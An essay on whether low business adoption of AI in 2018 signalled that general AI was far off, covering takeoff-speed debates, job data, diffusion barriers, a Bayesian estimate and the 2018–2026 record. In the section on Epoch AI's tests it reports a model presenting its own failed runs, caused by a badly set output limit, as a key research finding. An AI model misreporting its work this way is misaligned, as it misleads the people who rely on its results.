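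In *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake* (2019), the economist Wim Naudé concluded that neither mass unemployment nor a "Singularity" (explosive growth led by a superintelligent machine) was imminent, partly because AI was expensive and hard for businesses to adopt. But he used slow adoption mainly to explain why jobs were safe. His main reason for thinking general AI was far off was that scientists do not understand the brain well enough to copy it, which matters only if a machine has to work like a brain to match its abilities.

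*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) made a similar argument from different evidence and put the chance of general AI within ten years at no more than 1% to 2%. Its author argued that if general AI were that close, research would be producing one breakthrough after another and investors, who have money at stake, would be taking the possibility seriously, but saw neither happening.

### Whether general AI would have useful forerunners

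The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended the first step in a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Christiano argued that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. A slightly worse version of general AI would be worth almost as much, he argued, so it would already be transforming the economy when general AI arrived. His argument was about how general AI would arrive, and he was not arguing that it was far off.

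Christiano proposed calling takeoff gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. The research group AI Impacts looked for past occasions when output had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found one likely case, around the start of agriculture. Estimates of output from so long ago are very rough, so this exception weakens Christiano's case only slightly.

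Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, replied in 2021 that a small change in design can make an enormous difference to what a machine can do. His example was that chimpanzee brains are built much like human ones, yet humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees came nowhere near it. Christiano had already answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make AI useful and so will add any valuable general ability as early as they can. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that such jumps in ability are possible.

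He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons fall to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. An AI that can improve its own design might cross a similar threshold, with a modest effect just below it and a runaway effect just above.

Yudkowsky also objected that regulation and habit can stop a capable technology from having much economic effect, which could happen without any jump in ability. If scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, software that does it in an hour barely speeds up the vaccine's release, because approval takes most of the time. Software that designs houses is of little help where the law forbids building them. He expected world output to stay roughly on trend until an AI powerful enough to get around such barriers caused a catastrophe.

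Christiano has the stronger case on sudden jumps, at least for products that firms would pay a lot for, because many companies are trying to sell slightly worse versions of them. *Foom and doom 1* argues for a sudden jump but concedes that sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. The objection about regulation is harder to answer, because it applies however good the software is. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

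### How early the signs would appear

Even if Christiano is right, firms need not have been earning much from AI in 2018. If general AI doubled the world economy in 2033, 15 years after the early surveys, output would meet his condition by doubling between 2028 and 2032.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains why the effect could stay hidden for so long. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total growth until shortly before it dominates. For example, suppose AI's output equals 0.1% of everything else and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. In the fourth year the whole economy grows by 3.7%, which could be mistaken for an ordinary good year. By the end of the eleventh year, AI produces more than everything else.

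A forecaster in the fourth year would learn more from AI's growth rate than from its size. Around 2018 nobody had a reliable measure of that rate for businesses, because the Census Bureau had just asked about AI for the first time and McKinsey kept changing its definition.

The machine learning tools that businesses used in 2018 were mostly predictive models built for one job, such as spotting fraud, and they may not have been forerunners of general AI. The language models that led to today's AI assistants were still research projects, so a survey of what firms used could hardly have measured those models' potential.

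Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2020 against using economic growth to date the arrival of advanced AI. He was most concerned with the point after which people could no longer prevent an AI catastrophe, and thought it would probably come before growth accelerated. For instance, a company could use its best system to speed up its own research before selling it. Keeping the system private would mean giving up revenue that could pay for the next one, so this period might last months but is less likely to last many years.

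*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes growth in AI's capabilities from growth in its impact, which depends much more on how people decide to deploy AI. Surveys of firms measure impact, so a forecaster who wants to infer capabilities from them has to estimate how long firms take to use new capabilities.

### A test in American job data

A revolution in automation should show up in data on jobs even if firms describe their technology badly. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) looks for signs of one in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. It compares these reports with job descriptions from O*NET, a US government database.

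Pay, employment and published scores of each job's vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation in automation between jobs. The 25 most useful job features from O*NET explained about 55%. The strongest predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, as it does on an assembly line. If machine learning had begun to automate new kinds of work on a large scale, other features should have become better predictors by 2019. Scholl and Hanson found no such change. They also found no significant rise in the average level of automation, and jobs that became more automated did not generally lose pay or workers.

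Their premise is much like Christiano's. In *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so early signs of an automation revolution should appear in data like these.

The result about average automation is weaker than the result about which jobs were automated. An expert in 1999 might have called an office with spreadsheets highly automated, while an expert in 2019 would have thought it ordinary. Automation could therefore have risen without raising the reported scores, as Scholl and Hanson acknowledge. Job features also changed in ways that made jobs more suitable for automation, by enough to predict a moderate increase. But if standards shifted in the same way for all jobs, the shift would not hide a change in which features predicted automation.

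Other American data from the period also showed little sign that automation was accelerating. The Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations that writers on automation had used as examples and found little sign that job losses were generally accelerating. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that investment in software and equipment suggested automation was slowing. An essay published by the World Economic Forum (2017) noted that total factor productivity had stagnated in the United States and other rich countries since 2005.

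Together, these results are good evidence that no automation revolution was under way by 2019, but much weaker evidence that none was coming. Scholl later told Hanson that adding five more years of data changed the results little, according to a 2025 note in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, also on Overcoming Bias. Chatbots that could write essays and computer code arrived during those years. Job data can therefore stay flat while AI's capabilities improve a great deal, so they are a poor early warning of general AI.

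Scholl and Hanson also suggested that workers have little to fear if a revolution does come, because past automation did not predict changes in pay or employment. This goes well beyond their evidence, because machines that can do nearly every job may affect workers very differently from machines that can do some tasks within a job.

### Why useful tools can spread slowly

Sarah Constantin, who worked for the data software company Palantir in 2016 and 2017, gave a first-hand account in 2024 of what delays machine learning in large companies. A firm has to collect its data in one place before it can train a model on it. She had heard of a large aerospace manufacturer that kept its aircraft quality tests as scans of handwritten forms. In many factories, each machine stores its own records, which the operators of the next machine cannot see.

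Getting permission to use the data can be harder than finding it. One company required possible suppliers to spend more than $1 million on a secure room before it had agreed to buy anything. Some employees feared that new software would replace them or make their work look bad, and some departments did not want to share data with their rivals.

Someone then has to clean the data. If two columns in a factory's records are identical, they may be duplicates of one sensor's readings or come from two sensors that happened to agree that day, and only a person who knows the machine can tell. Even a working model may change nothing. At one of Palantir's customers, about ten data scientists produced a risk score for another department, whose head did not believe in statistics and threw the score away.

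Constantin concluded that AI would change big companies only as fast as people could negotiate and learn, as had happened with computers. Her evidence comes mostly from manufacturing, and a supplier hired to fix companies' data probably sees more chaos than usual. But her conclusion fits the early surveys, in which many firms lacked the records or skills needed for machine learning.

These obstacles would probably matter less for general AI. A new employee can read scanned forms and ask a colleague about the sensors, and so could software with an employee's abilities and access. The need for clean tables was a sign that the software of 2018 was far from general, but it didn't show how many years closing the gap would take. Permission may still be an obstacle, because a bank may be slower to trust software with its records than to trust a person.

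In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader argument that change will be slow. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from their diffusion, or spread through the economy as companies build products and people change how they work. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, they think AI researchers pay too much attention to benchmarks, which are standardised tests of ability, and so overestimate the technology's real-world impact.

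If new technologies normally spread slowly, low adoption in 2018 is weak evidence about the quality of the underlying methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual, but their distinction between progress in methods and adoption by firms weakens the argument that general AI must be far off because few firms used machine learning.

### How low adoption could delay general AI

Slow adoption might also slow the development of the technology. A developer of self-driving cars needs field trials to collect the data that trains the next version, so the pace of the trials limits how fast the cars improve. *Lab vs. Life* applies this reasoning to AI more widely. If general AI has to learn most of its skills from use in hospitals, factories and offices, slow adoption there will delay it. The delay will be shorter if AI can learn from work that software can check automatically, such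 as computer programs and mathematical proofs.

A lack of money could also delay general AI. In *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, Servaas Storm (2025) argued that generative AI was failing to deliver the promised gains and had peaked. In a second paper that year, Storm argued that the industry would inevitably fail to reach general AI by adding ever more data and computing power, partly because revenue would not cover the $5 trillion it planned to spend on data centres between 2026 and 2030.

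That spending averages $1 trillion a year. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, a tenth of that amount, although other companies also earn money from the same data centres. Storm may therefore be right that many investors will lose money. But an unprofitable data centre can still train models, and a financial crash would slow research without showing that general AI was technically hard to build.

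*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. *Thoughts on short timelines* took the calm of financial markets in 2018 as evidence against general AI arriving soon. By the same reasoning, this spending is evidence that general AI has become more likely to arrive soon, but the evidence is fairly weak because firms may also invest out of fear of falling behind.

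Some definitions of general AI include adoption. *Thoughts on short timelines* favours one that requires autonomous machines to contribute at least half of the global economy. Under that definition, slow adoption delays general AI however capable the machines are.

### How much low adoption should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose that in 2018, before looking at any adoption data, a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years. This is close to what AI researchers thought at the time. Fabius Maximus' *A Timeline for the Extinction of Jobs by Machines* (2017) cites a survey in which researchers, on average, gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45 years. A straight line between those figures gives about 17% for 15 years.

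Suppose that general AI is near in 200 of 1,000 possible worlds and far off in the other 800. Suppose also that business adoption in 2018 is low in 80% of the near worlds and 95% of the far ones. Adoption is then low in 160 near worlds and 760 far ones. A forecaster who sees low adoption knows that the real world is one of these 920, so the chance that general AI is near falls from 20% to 160/920, or about 17%.

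If a is the probability of low adoption when general AI is near, the general formula is:

P(near, given low adoption) = 0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8 × 0.95)

| Probability of low adoption if general AI is near (a) | Chance of general AI within 15 years after seeing low adoption |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20.0% |
| 0.8 | 17.4% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% |
| 0.4 | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 5.0% |

People disagree mostly about the value of a. Someone who expects a sudden jump, or expects regulation to suppress any earlier effects, would choose a value close to 0.95, and the surveys would barely change their forecast. Someone who expects useful forerunners many years in advance and quick adoption by firms might choose 0.4, which would halve the forecast.

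For a 15-year forecast, a value around 0.8 is easier to defend than 0.4, because general AI's forerunners might not have been on sale by 2018 and firms are slow to adopt even good tools. Low adoption is much stronger evidence against general AI within a few years. For example, the original 20% might consist of a 4% chance within five years and a 16% chance between five and 15 years. If low adoption has a probability of 0.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, the chance within five years falls from 4% to 1.3%, while the chance for the later period falls only from 16% to 15.7%.

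Low adoption should also affect beliefs about how general AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a sudden arrival one chance in three, as Christiano did. Suppose the forecaster also thinks that, if general AI is near, the probability of low adoption is 95% with a sudden arrival and 40% with a gradual one. The forecaster's probability that general AI is near then falls from 20% to about 13%, but the probability that it will arrive suddenly if it is near rises from 33% to 54%.

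This calculation assumes that gradual progress would have visible economic effects. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* objects that capabilities could grow gradually while the economy hardly changes, which would happen if regulation were the main obstacle. A forecaster who takes that possibility seriously should raise the 0.4, which makes both changes smaller.

### Why missing advantage is weaker evidence than missing value

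Executives in 2017 were asked about competitive advantage, but a lack of advantage is weak evidence of how good a technology is. In the two-firm example, competition passed the whole saving on to buyers, and it would have done the same with a far larger saving. Even general AI could spread through a market without giving any firm an advantage.

A lack of value is more informative than a lack of competitive advantage, because gains that go to buyers still count as value. If a technology has spread widely and prices, quality and working time are no better than they would have been without it, it probably isn't very powerful. Around 2018, however, few firms used machine learning, so the small total gain mostly reflected low adoption. Where firms did use it, the results were sometimes large, as with eBay's translation system.

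A forecaster who has already adjusted for low adoption should therefore not count missing profits as separate evidence. Firms can't profit from a technology they don't use, and competition may remove the profits of those that do use it. If a is 0.4, low adoption reduces the forecast from 20% to 9.5%. Applying the same adjustment again for missing profits would reduce it to 4.2%, although the forecaster would have learned almost nothing new.

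## The record since 2018: adoption, capability and forecasts

AI's abilities improved quickly in the years after 2018, so low business adoption that year was not a sign of slow progress to come. Much of the improvement grew out of research that almost no business was using in 2018.

### Research outside the surveys

In June 2018, the same month the Census Bureau sent out its first large survey on AI, OpenAI published the first GPT, a language model that learned by predicting the next word in a large collection of books. It then needed only a little extra training to handle tasks such as answering questions. In October, Google published BERT, which learned by filling in missing words in text. Today's AI assistants grew out of this research, most directly from GPT.

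Neither model could have affected the early adoption figures, which covered 2017 and early 2018. A survey a year later would hardly have captured them either, because the Census Bureau asked about producing goods or services, which left out research projects. Even if the question had included research, Google would have counted as one firm among hundreds of thousands.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models were scoring above people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. It was therefore sensible for a retailer to ignore them, but a forecaster had more reason to take an interest, because one lightly adapted model was now beating systems designed for a single task.

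### Adoption and capability side by side

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

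Here t is the time a skilled person needs, H is the time horizon, and b determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If H is one hour and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

The table sets METR's estimates beside the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI.

| Year | Firms using AI | What the survey counted | Time horizon of a leading model |
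|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 5.8% (2017) | Any of five technologies, over a year | About 2 seconds (GPT-2, 2019) |
| 2023 | 3.8% (autumn) | Use in producing goods or services, over two weeks | About 5 minutes (GPT-4, March) |
| 2025 | Between 6% and 10% (March) | As in 2023 | About 1 hour (March) |
| 2026 | 24.6% (October) | Use in any business function, over two weeks | Up to 27 hours (November) |

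The adoption column is a rough guide because the question changed, but no plausible correction would make adoption track the time horizon in the last column. Between 2019 and 2023, the time horizon grew about 150-fold while adoption stayed in single figures. Most of the rise in adoption came after the models became useful for everyday office work.

In the latest estimate, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They used newer and harder tasks than METR had in March 2025, so the rise from one hour to 27 hours is not an exact measure of growth. METR had little choice but to change the tasks, because the original ones mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When a model completes nearly all the tasks, estimates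 of the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% depend on a handful of failures or on guesswork. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

A 27-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unlike real work because a computer can score them, they require no coordination with anyone else, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR had already acknowledged these differences. Its values may be several times too high for ordinary office work, but an error of that size would barely matter compared with a rise from two seconds to more than a day. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the measure.

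### How forecasters did

Forecasters mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

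| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
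| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. AI researchers' forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

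The forecast errors get smaller further down the table. Forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests that a computer can mark, and somewhat underestimated how quickly its use at work would grow, but they were right about the economy as a whole. They could therefore be years out about AI's abilities and still predict its economic effects correctly, which makes it hard to infer one from the other.

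Todd has a stake in this result because he argued in March 2025 that general AI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. The misses are also less independent than they look. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one because he could not tell whether the new one would last. It did, so many forecasts were wrong for the same reason. If progress had slowed instead, the cautious forecasters might have looked right on every item.

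Company leaders fare worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that grades public predictions. Of its five settled forecasts, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But much as in Todd's table, three of the four failures were about work and the one success was about a contest.

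### High scores and work that still needs redoing

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average in the first round. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

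A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for staff on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so the index misses something an employer would care about.

AI work that is only partly acceptable may save little time. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report. An AI draft that takes six hours to check and repair saves four hours, but it saves nothing if the analyst has to repeat the research to find the mistakes. A draft good enough to send without checking saves all ten. Most of the economic benefit can therefore come from the last improvements in quality, long after benchmark scores have risen.

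Epoch AI's failure rate leaves out a chart-making task. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks models have mastered will always show them failing at what remains, but the result is still good evidence that they cannot yet do a researcher's whole job.

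Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, explain the slow economic effects differently. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025, that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects. For instance, drugs that AI helps to discover would still need years of clinical trials unless testing became faster.

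These explanations have different implications for a forecaster, but an adoption survey records a "no" either way. A firm that has tried AI on real work and found the results unacceptable has measured a real limit on what AI can do, while a firm whose managers are slow to reorganise has not. Epoch AI seems to have been measuring such limits, since it automated a task as soon as a model could do it reliably. A hospital that is waiting for a regulator clearly has not.

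Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the same distinction, because the three measures on which it found faster progress were mostly about programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. General AI would need to do open-ended work too, so time horizons and mathematics scores probably make it look closer than it is.

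### AI companies as an earlier signal

AI companies lack most of the usual reasons for slow adoption. Their staff understand the technology, get the newest models first and would gain a lot if AI sped up their research. Faster research would also produce better models sooner, so AI's effect inside these companies is much more directly relevant to when general AI arrives than its effect on a retailer.

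Even at an AI lab, the amount of use does not show how much AI helps. According to *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its coding agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. That figure measures effort, some of which may have been of little use.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is the clearest example of heavy use without a visible effect. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

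As with software releases, the work that AI does not speed up can become the bottleneck. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, and AI makes it five times faster. The project then takes 76% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Even instant coding would speed up the project only about 1.4 times, because choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results would take just as long.

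A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, gave a different impression. In an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if improvements are getting harder to find, because AI's help could then be large and still only keep progress steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it rests on measurements rather than an interview about a company's products.

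The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which gave METR 11 weeks of access to its internal data. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR credited about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, so without that help progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier.

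In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. They were therefore probably not trying to confirm a prior belief. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders cannot check it.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic benefited later than OpenAI from training models to reason step by step. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, when it introduced such models. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. The evidence for the doubling at Anthropic is therefore stronger than the evidence for what caused it.

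OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, raise the same difficulty. Developers track progress by the loss, also called log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct next word or word fragment a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

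In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to losses from OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold speedup was in loss, not in AI as a whole. Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Progress in the years before 2026 was slow only in pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while time horizons went from minutes to hours.

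The change in 2026 does not show that AI was speeding up research either. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so a backlog of ordinary human research produced results all at once. This is consistent with OpenAI's account and is the more likely explanation for most of the change.

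Companies' internal data can also be evidence against fast progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's records to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. The length of tasks that models completed reliably at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. Such records are more useful than the share of code that AI writes, because they show what models accomplish in the work that would have to speed up. Outsiders see them only when a company chooses to publish them.

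### The 2018 inference in hindsight

Low adoption was a poor guide to what AI would soon be able to do, and autumn 2023 shows this even more clearly than 2018. Fewer than 4% of American firms then used AI to produce goods or services, yet within about three years models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

The conclusion that general AI was far off may still prove right under some definitions. *Thoughts on short timelines* favours one that would require autonomous machines to contribute half of the global economy, which very probably will not happen by 2028. But in 2018 the post also looked for frequent research breakthroughs and serious interest from investors, and found neither. Both are obvious in 2026, so by the post's own tests general AI now looks much closer.

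Low adoption correctly suggested that the machine learning of 2018 was not about to transform the economy, and anyone who took "far off" to mean "not within five years" was right. But it was a mistake to extend this judgement about the tools on sale to research that had not yet produced any tools.

A single history provides only a little evidence about how often that mistake would occur. In the earlier example, the effect of low adoption on a forecast depended on a, the probability of seeing low adoption when general AI is within 15 years. Suppose a forecaster thought a was equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, and general AI does arrive by 2033. The forecaster should then raise the probability of 0.8 from 50% to 67%, which leaves a 33% probability of 0.4. If general AI has not arrived by then, the 2018 adoption figures provide no evidence about a.

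Language models might have stopped improving in 2019. The 2018 surveys would still have contained the same numbers, and people who took them as a sign of slow progress would now seem perceptive. Researchers study machine learning in this way because it went on to succeed, while most technologies with few users probably continue to have few. A fairer test would take a list of technologies that few firms used in 2000, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how many later improved as fast as AI has.
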